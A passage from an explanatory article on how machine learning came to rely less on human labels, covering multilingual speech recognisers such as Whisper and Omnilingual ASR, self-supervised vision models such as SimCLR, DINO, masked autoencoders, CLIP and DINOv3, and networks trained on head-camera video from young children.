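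Specialised systems could still be more accurate on the kind of speech they were trained for. Microsoft's 2016 system, trained on telephone speech, had made less than half as many errors as Whisper did on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, though the scoring rules were not identical.

### Sixteen hundred languages

Whisper's approach depends on people having already put transcripts online, and in most languages few have. Radford and colleagues found that a language's word error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in its transcribed audio. As a formula, with N hours of audio,

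error rate ≈ k / N^¼

A language with 10 hours of training data and an error rate of 60 per cent would need about 160 hours to reach 30 per cent, and 2,560 to reach 15. Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean did worse than expected for their hours of data, perhaps because they have less in common with the European languages that dominate the data.

Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, combines both approaches to reach more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no recogniser had covered before. Keren and colleagues first trained a wav2vec 2.0 model with about 7 billion parameters on 4.3 million hours of unlabelled speech, then fine-tuned it on 120,710 hours with transcripts. They compare it with three earlier systems:

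| System | Unlabelled audio | Transcribed audio | Languages transcribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, original version (OpenAI) | None | 680,000 hours, including translations | 97 |
| Universal Speech Model (Google) | 12 million hours | 90,000 hours | 100 |
| Massively Multilingual Speech (Meta) | 500,000 hours | 45,000 hours | About 1,100 |
| Omnilingual ASR (Meta) | 4.3 million hours | 120,710 hours | More than 1,600 |

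On 81 languages that Whisper also covers, Omnilingual ASR had an average character error rate of 5.6 per cent, compared with 22.6 per cent for Whisper large-v3, which had trained on about 5 million hours of audio. A few languages that Whisper handles very badly raise its average a lot, but Omnilingual ASR was better in 65 of the 81. Whisper was slightly better on a test of eight European languages with plenty of transcripts.

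Omnilingual ASR had a character error rate of 10 per cent or less in 78 per cent of the 1,570 languages in one evaluation. A transcript's character error rate is usually lower than its word error rate. If one character in ten is wrong and the mistakes fall at random, about 41 per cent of five-letter words contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.9⁵). Real mistakes tend to cluster, so usually fewer words are affected, but a transcript with that many errors still needs a lot of correction.

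The results were much worse where transcripts were scarce. Among 249 languages with over 50 hours of transcribed speech, the average character error rate was 3.1 per cent. Among 546 languages with less than 10 hours, it was 18.0 per cent, and only 36 per cent of them had a rate below 10 per cent. The quantity of transcripts probably accounts for much of this gap but not all of it. Keren and colleagues warn that the test recordings for some languages are of a few people reading clearly, while those for others are of spontaneous talk in noisy places.

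To get more transcripts, Meta paid native speakers of 348 languages to answer questions such as whether a few close friends are better than many casual acquaintances. This produced 3,350 hours of transcribed speech. Some speakers weren't comfortable writing their own language, so typists wrote the transcripts for them, or somebody digitised handwritten notes later. Checkers counted the sound of a rooster crowing in a recording as a critical error. When speakers of 206 of the languages checked a small sample, they found recordings filed under the wrong language in 20 cases.

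A variant of the system can transcribe a new language without further training if it is given a few transcribed examples at the time of use. With ten examples, its character error rate on 32 languages left out of training was 14.4 per cent, compared with 26.3 per cent for the best model given no examples. In German, one of the 32 languages, a model given no examples wrote "vas komt als nekstes" for "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next"). It transcribed the sounds almost exactly but did not follow German spelling.

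Spelling is a convention, so a model can't learn it from recordings alone, however many there are. People have to supply it through transcripts, a dictionary or ordinary text. Keren and colleagues therefore included only languages with an established writing system. An unwritten language has no correct transcript to predict, and wav2vec-U would have no text to match.

### What people still transcribe in 2026

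The best systems now make very few errors. 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company StepFun led an index for recorded speech by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in September. Its word error rate was 1.7 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent for the company's previous model. In December, Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026) announced a recogniser for 65 languages that costs ten cents per hour of audio, and described it as first in multilingual accuracy.

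Companies seldom publish full details of how they train such products, but research papers from the same year show that many of the transcripts used to train recognisers are now produced by other recognisers. *Curriculum-Based Noise Adaptation for Phoneme-to-Text Reconstruction in Visual Speech Recognition* (2026), a paper on lip-reading, calls training on these pseudo-labels "widely adopted". *Pandemonium* (2026) uses them for conversations in which people talk over each other, because good transcripts of such conversations are hard to find. Its developers selected 5,400 hours of web audio with a lot of overlapping speech and transcribed it with an existing recogniser. They then filtered out faults such as endlessly repeated phrases, and trained on the 4,600 hours in languages their model supported.

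Four years earlier, Whisper's developers had worked hard to remove machine-made transcripts. Both choices make sense, because the transcripts on the web in 2022 came from unknown and often poor recognisers, while developers who make their own can choose a good recogniser and discard doubtful output. For example, *Continued Pretraining for Low-Resource Swahili ASR* (2026) describes training on machine-labelled audio and keeping only segments for which the labelling model's confidence was above 75 per cent.

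These projects still use human transcripts, often in small amounts. The Swahili developers used about 3 or 11 hours of recordings with volunteer-checked transcripts. For Jordanian Arabic, *End-to-end Jordanian dialect speech-to-text self-supervised learning framework* (2026) reports starting from a mixture of manual transcripts and output from Google's speech engine. A first model trained on this mixture then transcribed more audio to train a larger model. Google's engine presumably learned from human transcripts, so even its output may depend indirectly on human work.

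People are harder to replace in testing, because counting a recogniser's errors requires a trustworthy transcript to compare its output with. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test of 300 clips that people recorded, with 1,482 marked items such as phone numbers, file paths and commands. Whisper's third large version and NVIDIA's Parakeet both had word error rates near 10 per cent on these clips, but Whisper got 87 per cent of the marked items right and Parakeet got 79 per cent. The word error rate doesn't show this difference because it counts a wrong digit in an account number the same as a missing "the".

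## 2018 to 2026: Learning to recognise objects without category labels

Learning without labels took longer to catch up on photographs. In 2020 a network trained on unlabelled pictures matched a standard supervised network on ImageNet, but the best supervised networks soon did much better. By August 2025 the gap had shrunk to about one percentage point, so the first expectation was failing for objects too. These scores still depended on people, who had labelled the test pictures and often chose training pictures that resembled ImageNet's.

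### Two views of one photograph

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced a contrastive method called SimCLR. A program makes two copies of each photograph in a batch, then randomly crops each copy and changes its colours. One copy of a frame of Rex might show his head tinted blue, and the other his back and some lawn in grey. The network turns each copy into a vector and learns to match the two vectors that come from the same photograph, instead of learning to predict a label.

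With 4,096 photographs in a batch, each copy has one right partner and 8,190 wrong ones. Training works better with many wrong partners, so SimCLR needs large batches. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) introduced MoCo, which avoids this need by storing vectors from earlier batches and using them as the wrong partners. Both methods treat photographs of two different German shepherds as wrong partners, because the program has no labels showing that the dogs are the same breed.

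Chen and colleagues found that the combination of alterations was critical. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network could match them by colour and learn little about dogs. Random colour changes remove this shortcut, but they also train the network to rely less on colour. That is fine for recognising dogs, but not for sorting ripe tomatoes from green ones. Whoever chooses the alterations therefore decides which differences between pictures matter, which was previously specified through labels.

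### A teacher made from its student

Contrastive methods need wrong partners because without them the network could give every picture the same vector, and every pair would match. Researchers call this failure collapse. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which prevents collapse without using wrong partners.

DINO uses two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher. Each turns a picture into scores for thousands of numbered slots, which have no meaning at the start, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The teacher gets a large crop of the photograph, and the student often gets a small one. Training adjusts the student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. If the student's crop contains only Rex's ear, its target is the teacher's output for a crop that shows most of the dog. The loss is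 cross-entropy, with the teacher's output in place of a typed label.

The teacher has no training of its own. After each step, its weights θₜ move slightly toward the student's weights θₛ:

θₜ ← λθₜ + (1 − λ)θₛ

With λ = 0.996, the teacher's weights move 0.4 per cent of the way towards the student's at each update. The teacher is therefore a running average of recent versions of the student, and it usually gives somewhat better descriptions than the latest version.

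The two networks could still agree by giving the same output for every picture, either putting everything in one slot or spreading the probability evenly. DINO adjusts the teacher's scores to prevent both. Suppose there are three slots, the teacher's average scores over recent pictures are 5, 1 and 1, and a frame of Rex gets 5, 1.2 and 1. The first slot would have the highest score for nearly every picture. Centring subtracts the averages, leaving 0, 0.2 and 0. The second slot now has the highest score, but its probability is only 0.38. Sharpening divides the scores by a small number, say 0.05, which gives 0, 4 and 0 and raises the probability to 0.96. DINO needs both steps because centring alone would push the teacher toward even probabilities, and sharpening alone would let one slot dominate.

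*LeJEPA* (2025) describes a method that uses no such devices and instead penalises the network when its vectors are not spread evenly in all directions. The method has more theory behind it, but its best result in one set of ImageNet experiments was 78.5 per cent, well below the newer versions of DINO, which were larger and trained on far more pictures.

### Hiding three quarters of the picture

He, Chen and colleagues (2021) returned to rebuilding pixels in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. Their masked autoencoder hides most of a picture's square patches. One network, the encoder, describes the visible patches, and a smaller one, the decoder, uses that description to fill in the rest. After this training, the developers discard the decoder and keep the encoder. When fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels, the largest version reached 87.8 per cent accuracy, the best result at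 the time for a method that used only ImageNet's pictures. But fine-tuning lets the labels change the whole network, so this figure is a weaker measure of what the network learned without them.

In *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the most useful descriptions in a masked autoencoder came from around the 20th of its 32 blocks. They suspect that the decoder was too small, so the later blocks had to help with fine detail. A network could also still fill in a missing square of grass by copying the grass next to it. Hiding squares of two by two patches instead of single patches made such copying harder, and in one comparison raised accuracy on ImageNet by 19 points.

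Yang and colleagues' own model, Pixio, has a deeper decoder and is trained with larger blocks of each image hidden. It did better than a somewhat larger DINOv3 model on several tests of judging distance and about as well at outlining objects, but worse at classifying ImageNet pictures. Other methods, including the one used to train the video model V-JEPA 2, predict a network's description of the hidden part instead of the pixels in the hidden part.

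### Captions in place of categories

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP learned from 400 million pictures paired with text from the web. The model was trained to match each picture with its own caption, and the captions of other pictures served as the wrong matches.

To classify a picture, a user writes a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a husky". The program then picks the phrase whose vector is most similar to the picture's. Suppose a frame of Rex has a similarity of 0.28 with "German shepherd", 0.25 with "husky" and 0.10 with "microwave". If the program multiplies these by 100 before applying softmax, "German shepherd" gets a probability of 0.95.

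One version of CLIP classified 76.6 per cent of ImageNet's test pictures correctly in this way, without training on ImageNet's labels. It was also much more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of picture than supervised networks with the same ImageNet accuracy. Anyone can change the list by typing other names, whereas the winning network of 2012 would have needed new labelled pictures and more training to make the same change. This counts against the second expectation, that each new task should require new data and new engineering, at least for naming tasks.

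### A test that still needs labels

SimCLR, DINO and masked autoencoders produce vectors rather than category names, so researchers need a way to test how good the vectors are. In the standard test, they freeze the network and use it to compute a vector for each of ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled training pictures. Then they train a single layer to predict the label from the vector, and count how often its first guess is right on pictures it wasn't trained on. A variant without the extra layer gives each test picture the most common label among the training pictures with the most similar vectors.

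Both versions use all the labels, but they use them for much less than supervised training does. DINOv3, Meta's newest model of this kind, has 6.7 billion parameters and represents each picture as a vector of 4,096 numbers. A single layer that sorts these vectors into 1,000 categories needs about 4.1 million weights, less than a thousandth of the model's parameter count. One layer can't do much to separate two categories if the frozen vectors mix them up, so a high score means the network had already separated most of the categories.

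In a harder test, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned SimCLR on only 1 per cent of ImageNet's labels, about 13 per category. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 85.8 per cent of pictures, a higher share than the winning network of 2012 achieved with all the labels.

The table gives first-guess accuracy on ImageNet. The figures from 2022 on come from *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), which takes the two supervised results from earlier work that used a slightly different procedure.

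| Year | Model | Learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ResNet-50, a standard network | Category labels | About 76.5% |
| 2020 | SimCLR | Pictures alone | 76.5% |
| 2021 | DINO | Pictures alone | 80.1% |
| 2022 | ViT-G (Google) | Category labels | 89.0% |
| 2023 | DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 87.3% |
| 2023 | ViT-22B (Google) | Category labels | 89.5% |
| 2025 | SigLIP 2 (Google) | Captions | 89.1% |
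| 2025 | Perception Encoder (Meta) | Captions | 89.3% |
| 2025 | Web-DINO | Pictures alone | 85.9% |
| 2025 | DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 88.4% |

SimCLR tied with the supervised network in 2020, but the comparison favoured SimCLR because its network was four times as wide. By 2025 the remaining gap was too small to mean much, given how many of ImageNet's labels are wrong. On a version of the test with corrected labels, DINOv3 scored 90.4 per cent and ViT-22B 90.9. On ObjectNet, a collection of deliberately difficult photographs, DINOv3 scored 79.0 per cent, ViT-22B 74.3 and Perception Encoder 80.2.

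Siméoni and colleagues contrast DINOv3 with rivals that learned from "massive human-annotated datasets". This seems a little unfair, because software did much of the labelling for the dataset used to train Google's supervised networks, a larger successor to the one Sun and colleagues used in 2017. By 2022 hardly anyone was paying people to label billions of pictures one at a time, whether or not they used DINO.

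### Finding the dog and calling it a dog

DINOv3's biggest lead is in describing the parts of a picture. Long training improved classification but made the vectors of unrelated patches too similar. Siméoni and colleagues fixed this by penalising the network when the similarities between a picture's patches drifted from those in an earlier version of the teacher. On a test of assigning every pixel to a category, the score rose from 50.3 to 55.7 out of 100, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.2 points. The best caption-trained model in the comparison scored 42.7 on the same test. Caption-trained models may do worse at this because captions seldom describe where things are.

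In another test, a program with no training on labels looked for the main object in a picture by grouping patches with similar vectors. It located an object in 66 per cent of the pictures in one collection using DINOv3's vectors, and in 21 per cent using SigLIP 2's. With good enough vectors, a program can often outline Rex even though nobody has outlined a dog for it.

A self-supervised vision model still can't name the objects it recognises. The names have to come from labels, captions or another model. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) includes tests of a system that outlines objects with self-supervised vectors and uses CLIP to name each outline. Siméoni and colleagues instead trained a text network on captions to match a smaller, frozen version of DINOv3. Given only the category names, the two networks together classified 82.3 per cent of ImageNet's pictures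 correctly, compared with 83.5 per cent for a Perception Encoder of the same size.

Learning names and learning features are therefore separate problems, and a network needs far less data to learn a name once it has learned the features. The 13 labels per category that SimCLR used would have been far too few to train a large network from scratch.

### Who chose the pictures?

DINOv3 learned without labels or captions, but people heavily influenced which pictures it learned from. Siméoni and colleagues began with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts. A program sorted these into clusters and drew a balanced selection of 1.7 billion. The researchers then added pictures that resembled those in established research datasets, as well as pictures from some of the datasets themselves, including ImageNet.

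One training step in ten used only pictures from ImageNet's competition set. With 4,096 pictures per step and a million steps, the network trained on each of those pictures about 320 times, and on the average Instagram picture about twice. In a shorter experiment, training on the full mixture gave an accuracy of 87.2 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 84.8 per cent for unselected Instagram pictures. The difference was larger on a test of recognising plant and animal species, at 87.0 against 70.1 per cent.

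*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes how DINOv2's developers had also started from trusted collections. They searched 1.2 billion web pictures for images similar to those in ImageNet and other datasets, and ended up with 142 million. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) reuses DINOv3's training pictures and, like DINOv3, takes them from ImageNet in one training step out of ten.

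To measure how much the choice of pictures matters, Yang and colleagues trained masked autoencoders on different collections, showing each network 5 billion pictures, counting repeats. The network trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, without labels, scored 77.2 per cent on ImageNet. The one trained on 2 billion pictures from the web scored 59.5 per cent, even after a program had filtered out some of the duller ones. But when judging distance in photographs of rooms, the network trained on web pictures made errors about a fifth smaller.

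Part of ImageNet's advantage is that the test pictures come from the same collection. But the collection is also unusual because voting on Mechanical Turk left mostly clear photographs of things that somebody had decided to name. Deleting the labels doesn't undo that selection. The first DINO and the original masked autoencoder learned only from these pictures, so their 2021 scores probably depended a good deal on that selection.

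The later results depend less on careful selection of the training pictures. ImageNet's pictures were not deliberately included in Web-DINO's training data, but it reached 85.9 per cent on ImageNet, and DINOv3 reached 84.8 per cent when trained on unselected pictures. These results suggest that by 2025 careful selection added a few percentage points on ImageNet and much more on specialised subjects.

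### Whether captions help at scale

Web-DINO comes from an experiment designed to separate the effect of captions from the effect of the pictures. Earlier comparisons were unfair because CLIP-style models were usually trained on billions of varied web pictures, while DINO-style models were trained on ImageNet or a similar dataset. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of model on the same 2 billion captioned web pictures, giving the captions only to CLIP. They then connected each frozen network to the same language model and tested it on 16 sets of questions about pictures.

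CLIP did better when the models were small, but it stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters. Web-DINO kept improving and was ahead on average from 5 billion parameters on. After training on 8 billion pictures, counting repeats, it had also caught up with CLIP on charts and printed text, where one would expect captions to help most.

Training on a higher proportion of pictures with writing in them was especially useful for charts and text. People wrote the words in these pictures, even if the program receives them only as pixels. The language model had also learned from text, and the researchers had further trained it to answer questions about pictures. The experiment therefore shows that a large network can learn to describe pictures without captions, but the answers still relied on a great deal of human language.

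Training on captions remains popular. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the nine highest-ranked combinations of a vision network and a language model all used versions of SigLIP 2, which is trained on captions. *TIPSv2* (2026) reports that a new caption-trained model outperformed a DINOv3 model of similar size on four of six tests, with less training data. Four of the six tests involved text, which gives a model trained on captions an advantage. If captions already exist and the product has to generate text about pictures, there is little reason to leave them out. Learning from pictures alone is much more attractive for satellite photographs or microscope slides, which rarely come with captions.

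### People and models labelling together

While some researchers at Meta were training models without labels, others were producing more labels than ever. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes a short phrase, such as "striped cat", and outlines everything that fits it in a picture or video. The web has plenty of captions, but hardly any pictures in which someone has outlined every object that fits a phrase.

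Carion and colleagues had one model suggest phrases for each picture and another draw the outlines. At first, people checked 4.3 million pairs of a picture and a phrase, judging whether each outline was good and whether any matching object was missing. The team then trained a language model on these decisions to do the checking, which roughly doubled the speed. This left people free to correct the difficult cases by hand, and the next round produced 122 million pairs. The main dataset has 52 million outlines for 4 million different phrases. The models alone produced a second dataset with 1.4 billion outlines.

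On the team's own test, which combines the quality of the outlines with whether the program notices that an object is there at all, SAM 3 scored 54.1. The best earlier system scored 24.6 and people scored 72.8. Short training runs showed what each kind of data contributed:

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Existing public datasets | 23.7 |
| Public datasets and machine-made labels | 32.8 |
| Public datasets and labels made with human help | 45.5 |
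| All three | 47.4 |

The labels made with human help improved the model more than twice as much as the machine-made ones, although they contained about a twenty-seventh as many outlines. This advantage may not last. Carion and colleagues kept pictures of food and drink out of training, then compared ways of teaching the model about them. Labels made and checked by models alone were slightly less effective than labels made with human help, but caught up as their number grew. The models that did the checking had learned from human decisions about other kinds of picture, so the method still relied on human work done earlier.

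### Where annotation is still the better choice

Plain supervised training remains hard to beat for a fixed list of categories and ordinary photographs. Siméoni and colleagues compared two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet's larger set of labels and the other trained to imitate DINOv3. At the usual picture size, the supervised network scored 89.6 per cent on the corrected ImageNet test and the other scored 88.9. On paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same objects, the supervised network fell to 58.4 per cent, while the other scored 81.3. A factory that inspects one product under constant lighting may reasonably prefer the supervised network, but it is probably a poor choice for a robot that has to work outdoors.

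Developers can also combine label-free pretraining with supervised fine-tuning. *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) compares networks that were all fine-tuned on the same labelled outdoor scenes. One that started from DINOv3 scored 74.7 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent for a supervised network more than three times its size. The networks also differed in design, so the starting point may not explain the whole gap.

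Specialist subjects need people for a different reason. According to Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), SAM 3 has trouble with terms such as "platelet" in medical images, but learns them quickly from a small amount of annotated data. Someone who can recognise a platelet has to provide that data, and a few hundred careful outlines from a haematologist are likely to help more than another million everyday photographs.

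Some questions about what a name covers, such as whether a "mirror" includes its frame, can't be settled by any number of pictures. Because people disagree about these questions, Carion and colleagues had three people annotate each phrase in their main test. They counted a program's answer as right if it agreed with any of the three.

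## 2019 to 2026: Comparing machines with how a child learns

Critics who wanted machines to learn independently often used children as the standard. In the interview *What can a Deep Learning system do* (2015), LeCun pointed out that babies aren't told the name of every object they look at, yet they learn that the world contains objects, that it has three dimensions and that an object hidden behind another is still there. LeCun and Hinton concluded that people learn mostly without supervision.

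Children get few labels, but they also start with a brain that evolution has shaped, and other people teach them a great deal. Since 2020 researchers have tested more directly whether machines can learn as children do, by training networks on video from cameras worn on children's heads. The networks learned some common words and a good deal about how objects move, but they recognised categories much less well than networks trained on carefully selected photographs.

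### What animals know at birth

In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) agrees that children can't be relying mainly on labels. One system that answers questions about pictures was trained on more than 10 million question-answer pairs. To get that many answers in her first year, a child would have to ask a question roughly every second she was awake.

But Zador, a neuroscientist, doubts that a cleverer way of learning from unlabelled experience explains the difference between children and machines, because many animals have hardly any time to learn. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born able to hunt. Each species of deer mouse digs its own kind of burrow, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the way their biological parents do.

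The genome can't store a finished brain, though. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying the target of each one takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits:

10¹⁴ × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides of four kinds. At 2 bits each, it holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, about 600,000 times too few to specify every connection in the brain. Zador concludes that the genome contains short rules for wiring a brain, and that these rules make certain things easy to learn. Infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, for instance, but they have to learn whose face is whose. On this view, training a network from random weights has to accomplish what evolution and childhood learning do together, so it is unfair to compare the network's million examples with the few a child needs.

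The argument works best for skills that animals have needed for millions of years. It explains less about how people recognise a microwave, which their distant ancestors never had to do, and Zador calls humans an outlier because they spend so long learning. But his examples also count against the expectation that machines must be able to learn on their own before they can act on their own. A spider hunts without direction, although it has learned little or nothing about hunting during its life. In that respect it resembles a driving program that its developers have stopped training.

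### Help from teachers, and practice without them

*Rethinking supervised learning* (Hernandez-Garcia, 2020) argues that children get more supervision than machine-learning researchers assume. Parents point at things and name them. Children learn broad words such as "dog" first and breeds later. Young zebra finches learning to sing depend on feedback from adult females as well as on imitation. Children also see far more than "a few examples", because they watch each object from many angles and in changing light. People do badly when they lack such experience, as most of us do at recognising upside-down faces.

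Hernandez-Garcia also counts evolution as supervision, along with the slow, smooth changes in what we see. A definition that broad makes unsupervised learning all but impossible. LeCun's claim was about labels, and a child doesn't learn the word "dog" from watching a dog turn around slowly. The narrower point about parents is harder to dismiss, because they do label many of the things a child sees.

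Unlabelled experience doesn't always help people, either. *Demystifying unsupervised learning* (Bröker, Holt and colleagues, 2024) reviewed experiments in which people practised a task without being told whether they were right. Practice helped in some experiments and hurt in others, which had seemed contradictory. Bröker and colleagues explain the difference by self-reinforcement, in which people treat their own guesses as correct and grow more confident in them. For example, someone who tells sheep from goats by their wool will misjudge a woolly goat, and each new woolly goat strengthens the mistake. If they know instead that goats point their tails upward, which sheep can't do, they get better with every animal.

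The same practice can help some learners and harm others. In one study, children practised regular plurals without correction. Younger children, who still made many mistakes, got worse at irregular plurals such as "mice", while older ones improved. Speech recognisers that train on their own transcripts also risk getting worse if those transcripts contain many mistakes.

The order of learning matters too. In some experiments, infants learned new categories if they heard labels at the beginning, but not if they heard them at the end or not at all. Developers train self-supervised models in the reverse order, on unlabelled data first and labelled data last. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, since infants already have months of unlabelled experience before the experiment.

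### Recording what a child sees

To compare machines with children fairly, researchers needed a record of what a child sees and hears. *SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes recordings from three children, Sam, Alice and Asa, who wore a small camera on a headband for about two hours a week. The recordings began when the children were six to eight months old and ended when they were two or two and a half. They total about 500 hours, 221 of them Sam's. All three mothers were psychologists. When a child refused to wear the camera, the family put it down nearby and let it run.

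BabyView, a newer collection, uses a sharper camera on a safety helmet, with sensors that record head movements. *The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) reports 868 hours from 31 families. By March 2026, the latest release had about 1,500 hours, according to *Baby Scale* (2026). The families are still unusual, since 24 of the 31 had a parent with a graduate degree.

A version of Whisper transcribed the BabyView speech and got 35 per cent of the words wrong in a sample that people checked. For the youngest children's own speech, the error rate was 108 per cent. It exceeded 100 because the program often turned babble into words nobody had said.

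### Sixty-one hours of Sam

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and two colleagues trained a network called CVCL on 61 hours of Sam's recordings. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) explains how it works. One part of the network had already learned, without labels, to describe frames from Sam's video. A second part turned each thing an adult said to Sam into a vector by averaging the vectors for its words. Training then matched frames with the words spoken at the same moment, as CLIP matches pictures with captions. A parent who says "ball" is often looking at something else, but over thousands of pairs the word appeared with balls more often than with anything else.

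In the test, the network got a word and four frames from Sam's videos, and had to pick the frame that showed the thing named. There were 22 categories with 100 trials each. CVCL was right 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing and 66.7 per cent for CLIP, which had trained on far more data. Suppose a network knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest. Its score is then

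k + 0.25 (1 − k)

so CVCL knew about 49 per cent of the answers and CLIP about 56 per cent.

This is an impressive result for 61 hours, but the comparison favours CVCL. The test used Sam's home and Sam's toys, which CLIP had never seen. CLIP also did poorly on ambiguous categories such as "hand" and "floor". On pictures of objects from elsewhere, CVCL scored 34.7 per cent (Dolan, 2024, *AI learns language through the experience of a single child*), or only about 13 per cent when corrected for guessing by the same formula. Its visual learning may have been ahead of its word learning, since *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) reports that the trained network can recognise objects for which it had learned no word.

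CVCL also received the speech as separate written words, typed out by college students, while Sam had to find the words in a stream of sound. Parents' talk is a form of weak supervision, much like captions on the web, so CVCL did not learn without labels. The experiment is evidence that ordinary talk describes what is in view often enough for a simple network with no built-in knowledge of language to learn some common nouns.

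Vong and Lake later used Whisper to transcribe the recordings of all three children. With about 3.5 times the original amount of Sam's data, the score on the first test rose only to 63.2 per cent. On a new test with 41 categories, the best networks scored 51 per cent when trained on Sam's recordings, 49 on Asa's and 43 on Alice's. Alice's parents often talked to each other about things out of view, which may explain her network's lower score.

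Two projects from June 2026 changed how the network learns. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a program that picks out possible objects and follows them for a few moments, then matches the parent's words to the whole set. This raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on a test with 15 of the categories. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports that a network can learn words from a single pass through a child's video in chronological order. CVCL had gone through its data many times in shuffled order, which no child can do.

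### Learning from the video alone

Other researchers left out the words. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) used only the pictures from SAYCam for training, and needed human annotations only to test the result. Long and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind. They trained the same network from scratch with the DINOv2 method on different collections, then gave each version the usual single-layer test on ImageNet:

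| Training data | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| SAYCam | 52.5% |
| BabyView, 430 hours | 52.2% |
| SAYCam and 430 hours of BabyView | 53.3% |
| SAYCam and 868 hours of BabyView | 53.3% |
| Ego4D, 3,670 hours from cameras worn by adults | 54.4% |
| ImageNet's own pictures | 77.6% |

Doubling the amount of BabyView video did not raise this score. Long and colleagues estimate from the trend in smaller samples that, to match people, the network would need more than 10 million hours of such video, or over 2,700 years at ten waking hours a day.

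That estimate extends a trend line to more than 7,000 times the data behind it, so the exact number means little. The human score is also an odd target, because it comes from practised adults, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that toddlers couldn't do this test. Part of ImageNet's lead comes from testing on the same kind of picture, but the 24-point gap is still large, and models trained on adults' video did almost as badly as those trained on children's. The difficulty seems to be learning from everyday video, which shows a few places over and over.

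Transcripts from the same homes were more useful. A small language model trained on 1.7 million words of BabyView transcripts picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 63.5 per cent of the time, about as often as a model trained on the same number of words of carefully transcribed speech to children. Training on 24.5 million words of the carefully transcribed speech raised the score to 78.3 per cent.

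In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) tested a network on skills that infants have. The network gets one frame of video and a tenth of the patches from another frame, less than half a second away, and has to predict the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the few patches from the second mainly show how things have moved.

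After training, a short program uses these predictions to answer questions. To outline Rex in a picture, it would shift a small patch of his back and have the network predict the next frame. His head and legs should move with the patch while the lawn stays still, so the program would mark the pixels that move as the dog.

Trained on 868 hours of BabyView, the network outlined objects about as well as some systems that had learned from human outlines, though not as well as the best one. Given two views of a scene, it correctly judged which of two points was farther away more than 90 per cent of the time. A version trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks, even when it went through the video only once, roughly in order of the child's age.

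These results weaken the claim that everyday video is too poor to learn from, at least for motion, depth and the boundaries of objects. But the network doesn't learn the names of things, and the researchers wrote the short programs that turn its predictions into answers. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have built similar procedures into the brain, which would bring their account close to Zador's. Like earlier video predictors, the network also produces a blurry image when several futures are possible.

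### Counting the hours

At ten waking hours a day, a child has been awake for about 7,300 hours by her second birthday.

| Learner | Experience |
|---|---|
| Child at two | About 7,300 waking hours |
| CVCL | 61 hours of video paired with speech |
| Aw and colleagues' network | 868 hours of video, or 132 from one child |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 53,200 hours of speech |
| Whisper | 680,000 hours of transcribed speech |
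| CLIP | 400 million captioned pictures |
| DINOv3 | About 1.7 billion pictures |

Sullivan and colleagues wrote that a child's visual experience up to age two and a half is two orders of magnitude larger than SAYCam. At ten hours a day, that experience comes to about 9,100 hours, which is 18 times the whole collection and 41 times Sam's share. CVCL learned from under 1 per cent of what Sam saw in that time, so its failures are weak evidence of what a network could learn from all of it.

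Machines clearly use more speech than people do. At 150 words a minute, the audiobooks used to train wav2vec 2.0 contain nearly 500 million words, while Long and colleagues estimate that people need tens of millions to become proficient speakers. For pictures, the gap is smaller than it looks. At five frames a second, the rate Long and colleagues used for the children's video, a two-year-old would have seen about 130 million pictures, so DINOv3 had about 13 times as many. The larger difference is in variety, because many of the child's pictures show the same scenes, such as the kitchen at home.

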